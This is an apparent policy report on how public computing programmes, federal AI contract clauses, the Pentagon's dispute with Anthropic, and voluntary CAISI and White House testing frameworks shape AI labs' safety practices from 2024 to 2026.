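The NAIRR pilot's first call for proposals favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which made safety a research topic rather than a condition on how users work. Frontier labs donate to the pilot. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide for one university's staff, lists credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among the benefits. A professor who uses those credits has to accept the company's usage policy, so some safety rules in the pilot pass from a private lab to a publicly funded researcher. Similarly, the *Acceptable Use* policy of ACCESS, the foundation's sister programme for supercomputer time, requires users to obey the terms of any outside application they reach through it.

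The Energy Department's more ambitious Genesis Mission combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform. President Trump's order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires outside collaborators to follow strict cybersecurity rules and comply with classification, privacy and export controls. It also calls for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users, but it does not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities.

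The Genesis Mission executive order left the Department of Energy to decide who could use the platform and how to vet them (Sokhansanj and Arnold, *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, 2025). In March 2026 an expert group was still devising the vetting plan (US Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, 2026). In July the department demonstrated the platform and announced awards to 278 teams from 342 institutions (FedScoop, *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, 2026). Users choose a frontier model from a menu and start work without a separate purchase. American Science Cloud currently restricts its part of the platform to approved teams with the smaller, nine-month awards (American Science Cloud, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

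The labs are again suppliers, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the companies listed in the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2026). Sokhansanj and Arnold worry that federal rules might not cover a private scientist who combines a federal AI model with privately funded laboratory work, or a company that builds a similar platform of its own. Mondaq's legal commentary *Genesis Mission* predicts that the department's standard agreements will become a requirement for joint research with the government. If it is right, the practices most likely to spread are data security and checks on foreign participants.

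Britain's AI Research Resource is open to companies as well as universities. Everyone who logs in to its Isambard-AI supercomputer accepts the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*. Users must publish useful results, obey export controls and answer due-diligence questions truthfully. They may not put the machine to "any commercial use". The university can halt a program to protect the system or other users, and can close the account of anyone who seriously breaches the terms. The main terms do not require users to test models.

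One clause requires Isambard's users to run AI "in accordance with any governmental guidance, regulations and/or law". Guidance is not normally binding, but this clause makes following it a contractual duty, which may be more than its drafters intended. If the British government published advice on testing models before release, Isambard's users would have to follow it, while other developers could ignore it. The clause refers users to the Office for AI for details, but the government had absorbed that office into a larger department by early 2024, so nobody seems to be maintaining the clause closely.

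Ethics review happens earlier, when people apply. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million chip-hours and made "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" one of four scoring criteria. The assessors were other applicants, who each read up to five proposals. They may know the science well, but they have no particular training in spotting dangerous projects, and each applicant's plan for managing risks is self-attested.

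The EU's existing AI factories are free to use. In return, users generally agree to acknowledge the help, take part in publicity events and write a final report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*. A second tier, the gigafactories, will have many more paying customers. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), EU money can cover at most 17% of the investment in computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. Public users receive computing time in proportion to this public funding, and the companies that build the facility can sell the rest.

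Each gigafactory must screen every request for access, including requests from customers of a cloud company that rents part of the building. A public body must approve in advance any deal with a foreign entity that might raise concerns about the EU's security, autonomy or strategic interests. An American lab that wanted a large share of a gigafactory might well need that approval. Among the current terms for public computing, this approval rule is the closest to a condition that a frontier lab would have to meet to get access, but its purpose is to control foreign influence. The tender's minimum requirements do not oblige users to test their models.

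The project must comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. But that law applies to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it, so these developers must run the evaluations whether or not they use a gigafactory.

Safety also carries little weight in choosing the winners. Bidders can earn up to 15 of 100 technical points for quality of service, which includes security, trustworthiness and customer support. The technical mark makes up 40% of the first-stage score, so quality of service counts for at most 6% of that score. The EU has already made concessions to attract tenants. Global cloud companies that rent capacity may be exempt from the rules that keep data and control inside the EU, partly because their business would help cover a new facility's costs.

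Publication terms can even work against safety. The regulation lets the EU give free computing time to projects that build open frontier models, which must then be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. Isambard's users also promise to share what they learn. Sharing is a fair return on public money, but frontier labs sometimes withhold a model because it could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, and a duty to publish makes it harder to withhold one.

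### The lease that required an evaluation agreement

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for data centres capable of training frontier models. The aim was to let companies build "at speed and scale" (White House, *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, 2025).

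The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), set out what the leases should require. Tenants would follow government-selected standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security that had to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Tenants would also report their investors and accept limits on any investors the departments objected to.

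The evaluation term was the most novel. Companies that owned or operated a data centre on a site would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreement would provide for "collaborative research and evaluations on AI models developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored" there, to assess national-security and other significant risks. A separate term called for regular assessments of the national-security implications of models developed on the sites.

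The condition was broad because it covered even models that a company only ran or stored at a site. If a lab had trained a model on private land and then served it to customers from a federal site, that model would have been subject to evaluation. To avoid this, the lab would have had to keep its best models off the site, which would have made the site much less useful.

But the duty to sign fell on the data centre's owner or operator. Labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and a cloud company cannot promise access to a model that belongs to its customer. The departments would have needed a flow-down term, which requires the signer to put the same duty in its contracts with customers, to reach the lab. The evaluation clause also set no standard for a model to meet and gave the institute no power to stop a release. And the departments could leave out any term they judged inconsistent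 with national security or the public interest.

Whether labs would have accepted the terms depends on what the land was worth to them. Tenants would have paid market rent, covered the government's costs and bought enough new clean power to run the data centre, so the benefit would mainly have been time. Suppose a federal site would let Marlow, the hypothetical AI lab, open a data centre nine months sooner than a private one, and each month of that capacity earns it $100 million. The lease would then be worth up to $900 million to Marlow, and it would accept a good deal of testing to get it. If a private site would be ready just as soon, a single unwelcome term could lead Marlow to choose that site instead.

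Nobody found out how the safety conditions in Biden's order would work in practice. The order set a deadline of June 30, 2025, for choosing the winning companies. On July 23, President Trump revoked the order in one sentence of its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which offers qualifying data-centre projects loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements.

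The plan to use federal land continued after Biden's order ended. On July 24 the Energy Department named four of its sites for private data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The department is no longer instructed to include an evaluation agreement. Any such requirement would have to come from its own lease terms, which it can still write as it sees fit.

### Do researchers take the rules with them?

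Public computing might matter more through the people who learn on it. Genentech's co-founder had worked under the gene-splicing rules in a university laboratory, and veterans of the Navy's reactor programme later ran INPO. A doctoral student who trains their first model on a public supercomputer could similarly join a frontier lab, or start a company that supplies one.

Almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023. Programme leaders also count on researchers moving to industry. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs the new NAIRR centre, and its deputy director said in the announcement that the work leads to start-ups and products and can help develop a workforce (SDSC, 2026). The Energy Department hopes Genesis will train 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade, according to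 Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). These are hopes, and neither source gives figures on where earlier users went or which habits they kept.

The larger weakness in the argument is that people can only pass on what they have learned. A gene-splicing scientist in 1976 had to follow containment rules in every experiment. A student on Isambard-AI learns to protect passwords, respect export controls and answer an ethics question, but does not have to test a model for dangerous abilities. People who train on NAIRR or Genesis may also learn on the labs' own models, so they could arrive at a lab already used to its way of working.

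Safety tools may spread more easily than safety habits. The Genesis slides list several teams that write reusable software, including teams for model evaluation and for safety and security. If one of them produced a good test, such as one for whether a model can help design nuclear weapons, a lab could adopt it without using a public computer. The slides' list of teams is not evidence that any lab has done this.

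Britain's 2026 call sorted applications into three tiers and used a partial lottery to help decide which got computing time. This created, probably by accident, a way to study the effects of access. Researchers could follow successful and unsuccessful applicants from the same tier for several years and compare where they went to work and how they tested their models. Because both groups answered the ethics question, the comparison would measure only the added effect of using the machine. It would also provide little evidence about frontier labs unless enough applicants went to work at them.

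### What would give computing the force of nuclear fuel

US conditions on nuclear fuel exports worked best while buyers had no other supplier. Labs, by contrast, already get nearly all their computing from private companies, so a government would barely inconvenience them by refusing them time on a public machine.

A government could try to become a supplier that labs need. Even to matter to just one lab, Anthropic, it would have to offer computing worth a sizeable part of $70 billion a year. Voters might reasonably question buying chips for companies that can raise the money themselves, especially when the chips will be out of date within a few years.

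Controlling something scarce that private computing depends on would be cheaper. Where the wait for a grid connection is long, federal land with power and permits could be worth a lot to a lab, as in Marlow's case. Chips are another possibility, since the EU regulation allows EuroHPC JU to negotiate bulk contracts for advanced processors that gigafactory builders can use. Access to those contracts would be valuable in a shortage. Neither advantage is likely to last, because high prices encourage companies to build power plants and chip factories.

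Governments could also work through the cloud companies. A lease of public land or a government cloud contract could require the company to impose the same security and testing terms on every frontier developer it hosts, including those on its private sites. The terms would then apply where labs actually buy their computing. The cloud companies would resist. Google and Microsoft develop competing models, and a lab would not want its cloud provider inspecting its work, so someone else would have to do the testing. A lab could also avoid the terms by moving to a host with no public contracts, or to another country, unless several governments set the same terms.

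If governments did close off every alternative, a lab that refused the terms could not build frontier AI. Such a condition would have the force of law, but a legislature could debate an actual law openly and give the labs a right of appeal. The condition would also give officials great power over what the labs build. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on Claude when the Pentagon was only a customer, and a government that controlled a lab's computers could apply much more pressure.

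The next president revoked Biden's conditions with a single sentence. A signed lease is harder to undo because changing it usually requires the tenant's agreement too, so a company that had signed one before July 2025 might still be bound by its evaluation clause today.

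## What have government contracts demanded of AI labs?

US agencies now buy AI under several sets of special terms, few of which require a lab to make its models safer. Most protect the government's data, keep political opinions out of a model's answers, or exempt the government from limits that a lab places on its customers.

| Where the term comes from | What it requires | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
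| "Unbiased AI" rules, 2025 | Truthful answers without an ideological slant | Political neutrality |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Protection of source code, model weights and training methods | Security |
| Pentagon memorandum, January 2026 | Permission for "any lawful use" | Freedom of use |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Limits on who may handle government data | Data protection |
| GSA clause | Limits on foreign control of the AI | Security |
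| GSA clause | Notice within seven days if a model's safeguards weaken | Safety |
| GSA clause | Priority over the supplier's own conflicting policies | Freedom of use |

### Unbiased answers and stolen weights

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Under these principles, models should answer truthfully, prioritize accuracy and indicate uncertainty, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements. In December the White House budget office issued purchasing guidance to implement the order and declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment".

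The law firm Baker Botts warned in March 2026 that this phrase might expose suppliers to liability under the False Claims Act, which the Justice Department has used against defence contractors with poor cybersecurity. Each invoice from a supplier that broke the rule could count as a separate false claim, which could make violations expensive.

The Energy Department has gone beyond general guidance. According to Tillipman, a department letter instructs contracting officers to put an "unbiased AI" clause in the relevant contracts and warns that breaches may lead to termination. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier, so it can bind a lab that sells nothing directly to the department.

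Truthfulness is partly a safety matter, since a model that invents facts can mislead a doctor or an engineer. But there is no agreed test for ideology. Baker Botts pointed out that officials could treat a company's checks for racial or sexual bias as ideological, even where state law requires them.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for its AI suppliers, to protect their source code, model weights and training methods from theft and tampering. Baker Botts calls the framework "CMMC for AI", after the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for contractors, and said in March 2026 that the requirements were still to come. Four months later the Pentagon suspended outside audits under the contractor scheme, so an AI framework modelled on it might also rely on suppliers to assess themselves.

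Section 1513 could still influence a lab's commercial business more than ordinary defence cybersecurity rules do. A factory can keep the Pentagon's drawings on a small separate network. But if a lab's government and commercial models have nearly the same weights, a thief could steal the commercial copy instead, so to protect the Pentagon's model properly, the framework would also have to cover how the lab stores its commercial models.

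### How the GSA clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a catalogue of standing contracts that federal agencies use to buy much of their technology. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft AI clause that suppliers would have had to accept within 60 days or lose their place in the catalogue. After two rounds of public comment, the agency released a much narrower version, which took effect on October 19.

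| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who sells AI to the government or uses AI while doing government work | Suppliers of language models, or of products in which one is a material feature, that handle government data |
| When it does not apply | No exemption for a contractor's internal tools | When the contractor uses the model only internally, or the government neither needs nor uses the product's AI features |
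| Who else is bound | The contractor answers for every company that directly or indirectly provides its AI | Subcontractors that do AI work on the product and handle government data |
| Political neutrality | No "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| The supplier's own limits | No refusals based on the supplier's policies, and a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" | The clause overrides conflicting policies and terms of service |

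The change in flow-down (the passing of a contractor's obligations to its subcontractors) matters most for labs, because agencies often get their models through cloud companies and other intermediaries. Nvidia had argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who made the model. According to the law firm Wiley's client alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final text defines a subcontractor as a company that processes, transmits or handles government data. A lab that runs its model for a reseller's government customers would therefore be covered, but a lab that hands over its model and never sees a prompt, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, might not be.

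The most controversial part of the draft restricted suppliers' safeguards. It said an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". Baker Botts read this as applying to the filters, standing instructions and usage rules around a model, not as an order to retrain it. The firm also found a contradiction in the clause. Labs make models refuse some questions because the models answer them unreliably, so a ban on refusals could produce the untruthful answers that the same clause prohibited.

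The final text seems to have dropped or at least softened the ban on refusals. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the text in detail but mentions neither the ban nor the licence for any lawful purpose. The new clause requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about any material change that decreases "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", which would be an odd requirement if contractors were not allowed to have guardrails. But the clause still takes priority over a contractor's terms of service, so a usage rule that conflicts with it has no force.

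The seven-day notice is the clearest safety term in any of these contracts, though a modest one. It requires a supplier to report that its safeguards have weakened, but not to have safeguards in the first place. Only the government gets the warning, even if the public uses the same model.

The government may also run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may stop using a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that testing for bias was hard to criticise but that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought an administration could still use the accuracy wording to push suppliers towards its politics, but with less room than before.

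The GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing rules, not as a formal regulation. The agency can withdraw the clause or turn it into a regulation after further public comment.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon asked for unrestricted use before the GSA did. In the autumn of 2025 it wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" wording go into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

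Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. This resembles a manufacturer's warning that a crane cannot safely lift more than ten tonnes. For surveillance, it argued that AI allows forms of monitoring that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote the existing laws. That is a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, on which an AI company has no special authority.

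The Pentagon objected mainly to giving a supplier a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

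On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

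Amodei refused on February 26. Trump's ban and Hegseth's announcement to military contractors followed the next day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI says the contract it signed after the ban allows all lawful purposes but includes wording, mostly tied to existing law and Pentagon policy, against domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The company kept control of its safety systems and added stronger wording on surveillance a few days later. News reports said that xAI had also accepted lawful use for classified work, and that Google did so in April.

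It is disputed how much OpenAI's limits add. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just taken his company's place, but a limit that only repeats the law does add little, because the Pentagon must obey the law anyway. A safety system the lab controls could do more if it can actually block uses the lab objects to.

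### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | District court in California, August 27, 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
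| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | The Pentagon won by two votes to one |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found little evidence for the government's fears. Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin treated Michael's email as further evidence that the security reasons were a pretext, and noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. She ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not punish one for its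 opinions.

The appeals court focused on future versions of Claude. It answered the point about access by saying that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon will need new models, and Anthropic decides through training how each one behaves. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

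Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. She thought "manipulate" must mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with "sabotage". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority's reading could affect every lab, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. At its broadest, the ruling lets the Pentagon treat that safety training as manipulation that denies a product's function. CCIA, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors,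 according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. They had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that they would agree, since the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both rulings stand for now, so civilian agencies may use Claude and contractors may deal with Anthropic on non-military work, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those that contractors supply.

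### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The government argues that military decisions belong to officials who answer to voters, Congress and the courts, not to company managers, who answer mainly to owners. If every supplier could add its own limits, the armed forces might be unable to use one model for surveillance and another in a war its maker opposed. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not reserve control over lawful military uses of a product the mission depends on. The appeals court had shown some sympathy for this view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation because that would have meant judges managing how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

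Opponents first question the word "lawful", because the government interprets the law for itself, sometimes in secret, and courts can take years to correct it. EFF made this argument against the GSA's March draft in Deeplinks' *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026), citing the government's "loose interpretations of the law" and its "willingness to do illegal spying". EFF and three other groups wanted the agency to start again. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

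The government has a strong case that a supplier should not approve individual operations, but Anthropic's limits were in the contract from the start, and the Pentagon had accepted them for almost a year. The Pentagon could have let the agreement end and bought from someone else. The stronger objection to its conduct is that it tried to make refusing its terms ruinous for a company's private business.

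The case for the limits has a weakness too, since a private company offers poor long-term protection against government surveillance. The company can change its policy or owners, or lose the contract to a less scrupulous rival. If Americans need protection from AI surveillance, a law would protect them whichever lab won the contract.

The dispute complicates the hope that public purchasing will make AI safer. A government can use its purchasing power to demand safeguards or their removal, depending on who holds office. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued within days of a June 2026 executive order on AI, strengthens this power. It tells defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. Tillipman points out that this includes contracts on which the company is only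 a subcontractor.

Separate government versions of AI models, such as Claude Gov, limit the damage when a government wants safeguards removed, because the changes don't reach ordinary users. The separation also keeps the government's safety demands from reaching those users.

### Requiring a safety review before purchase

Agencies could instead refuse to buy a model until someone had reviewed its safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed something similar in May 2026. Agencies could require every bidder's model to pass the review, or give extra credit to bidders whose models had passed. Tillipman thinks extra credit is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour to win it before anyone has announced a mandate.

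California already uses its purchasing to encourage AI safeguards. State guidelines from 2024 tell agencies to assess the risks of generative AI products before buying them. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to develop certifications in which AI companies would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also let the state make its own judgement about companies the federal government had labelled supply-chain risks. A lab selling to both governments could therefore face federal demands for fewer safeguards and state demands for more.

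The obvious weakness of California's certifications is that companies would describe their own safeguards. An AI company could overrate its safeguards, as the defence contractor LOGZONE did when it scored its own cybersecurity. The order also concentrates on harms that a public service might do to the people who use it, so a model could pass easily and still help someone make a biological weapon.

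Most purchasing offices couldn't run a better review themselves because they lack the specialists, the test equipment and the classified information about threats. Tillipman has proposed a central testing body that would publish common standards and help agencies before they deploy an AI system. This would also spare labs from taking a different test for every agency, much as FedRAMP did for cloud companies.

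Some suppliers would object to the cost, as they did with the Pentagon's cybersecurity audits, and a long safety review could leave agencies with only a few large labs to choose from. A rule could avoid much of this by applying only to the most capable models, whose developers can afford the tests. A company that built a product on one of those models could rely on the developer's review.

The choice of which model to review would also matter. Suppose Marlow, the hypothetical AI lab, sells agencies last year's model while its private customers use a much stronger one. The government would learn little about the stronger model by reviewing the one it buys. An institution-wide condition would cover every model Marlow offers, which would do far more for public safety. But it would also give Marlow a much better reason to give up its government contracts, which earn it little.

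The GSA and Pentagon disputes raise the hardest objection, which is that officials who could decide which models were safe enough to buy could also call a model unsafe because it refused their requests or disagreed with their politics. The GSA's March draft would have let the government secretly test models for ideological content and suspend a model based on the results, with no way for the supplier to challenge them. A fairer review would follow published standards, keep only the dangerous test questions secret and give the lab a right of appeal. Congress could write those protections into a purchasing law, as it did with accessibility requirements in Section 508, so that an agency could not drop them in its next draft.

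## Why do AI labs accept government testing that they may refuse?

No federal law requires AI labs to let the government test their models before release, but five leading American developers have agreed to such testing. If they agreed because they want government business, public purchasing already affects their commercial models, even though it supplies little of their revenue. They may have had other reasons, and the order of events helps show why they agreed.

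### Testing agreements since 2024

On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first labs to sign testing agreements with the Commerce Department office now called CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the office would get access to major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing results.

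On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give testers a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what it could do for someone who got past them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

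CAISI is also linked to federal purchasing. Tillipman reports that in March 2026 it agreed to help the GSA evaluate AI for USAi, a platform where agencies try out and adopt models.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The White House then drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days with each such model before wider release. Officials cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it began, reportedly after calls from technology leaders, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Twelve days later, on June 2, President Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

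*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners are meant to help protect critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in its section on this process authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models.

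Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order does not specify how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never meet the definition.

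### A framework the public cannot read

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House declined to publish the framework itself, which is not classified, even though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

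More than ten companies discussed the framework at the White House the next day. 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, reports that it covers closed models but not open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Participants were still discussing whether to meet again to settle details, so the text may not have been as final as the official suggested.

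In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework to be published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). On October 13 it was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a lab is doing what it agreed to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges each model against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

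By September 30, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had also signed a public White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on independent audits and internal controls. The commitment appears to be morally rather than legally binding (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

### The case that purchasing supplies the pressure

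Within days of the June order, OpenAI promised to give the government early access, and Anthropic praised the order as "an important step". Tillipman accepts that companies welcomed an order that cannot compel them partly because they hoped to help write the terms. But she puts more weight on the fact that they were federal suppliers that wanted more business and had just watched the government try to cut off Anthropic over a contract dispute. In her view, the order can truthfully disclaim any mandate because government purchasing will compel companies instead. She describes three ways this could happen.

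Congress could act first by passing a law, modeled on Section 508 for accessible technology, that allows agencies to buy only models the government has evaluated. This is the most open of the three routes, but she thinks it may never happen.

The president could also act without Congress. An executive order leads to a memorandum from the White House budget office. The government then changes its purchasing rules or allows temporary departures from them, which can take effect sooner. The "unbiased AI" rules went from a presidential order to a contract clause this way. FedRAMP had similarly grown from guidance into a condition of selling cloud services to the government.

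Individual contracts are the least visible way to pressure labs to accept testing. An agency could give bidders credit for taking part in the testing framework, or consider participation when deciding whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract. A main contractor could also require participation from the lab whose model it uses. Officials could do this without announcing a policy. A company that lost a contract could challenge the visible terms, but probably not the classified benchmark they rely on.

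Agencies would have a reason to prefer tested models even if nobody told them to, because a completed government evaluation would protect them from blame if the model they chose later caused a serious breach. The June order also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help public bodies and infrastructure operators get access to covered models where appropriate, so the designation could help labs win customers. That would be odd, because the designation marks a model as potentially dangerous and does not certify that it is safe.

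Tillipman's three routes are mostly predictions. Published accounts of the GSA's October clause, the broadest set of AI contract terms so far, do not mention any requirement to join the framework.

### Which agreements came before which threats

| Date | What the labs did | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to US testing | California's legislature is considering an AI safety bill |
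| January 2025 | | Trump revokes President Biden's order on AI safety testing |
| May to August 2025 | OpenAI works with British and US testers on new products | The Pentagon signs agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July |
| February and March 2026 | | The government bans Anthropic's products and calls it a supply-chain risk |
| May 5, 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to US testing | The White House is working on an AI order |
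| June 2 | | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 12 | Anthropic switches off two models | The Commerce Department restricts their export |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | The government had asked it to |
| June 30 | Anthropic promises the government more access | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two testing agreements in 2024, almost a year before the Pentagon's contracts. They may already have hoped for government work, but they had little of it to lose. Google and xAI both signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, yet CAISI did not announce testing agreements with them for another ten months. So a large federal contract was neither necessary for a testing agreement nor enough to produce one quickly.

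Biden's order had required AI companies to test their models and share the results. After Trump revoked the order in January 2025, OpenAI kept working with CAISI. As with the hiring changes that Miller studied, this suggests that the company found testing useful or cheap enough to continue. However, the Pentagon's contracts soon gave OpenAI a new reason to please the government.

Tillipman's explanation fits the 2026 agreements better. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed about two months after the government showed how harshly it could treat a supplier. They also signed within weeks of the Mythos announcement, which raised concerns about AI and hacking. The dates alone can't show which event mattered more.

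### Export controls and the release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On June 12 it received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

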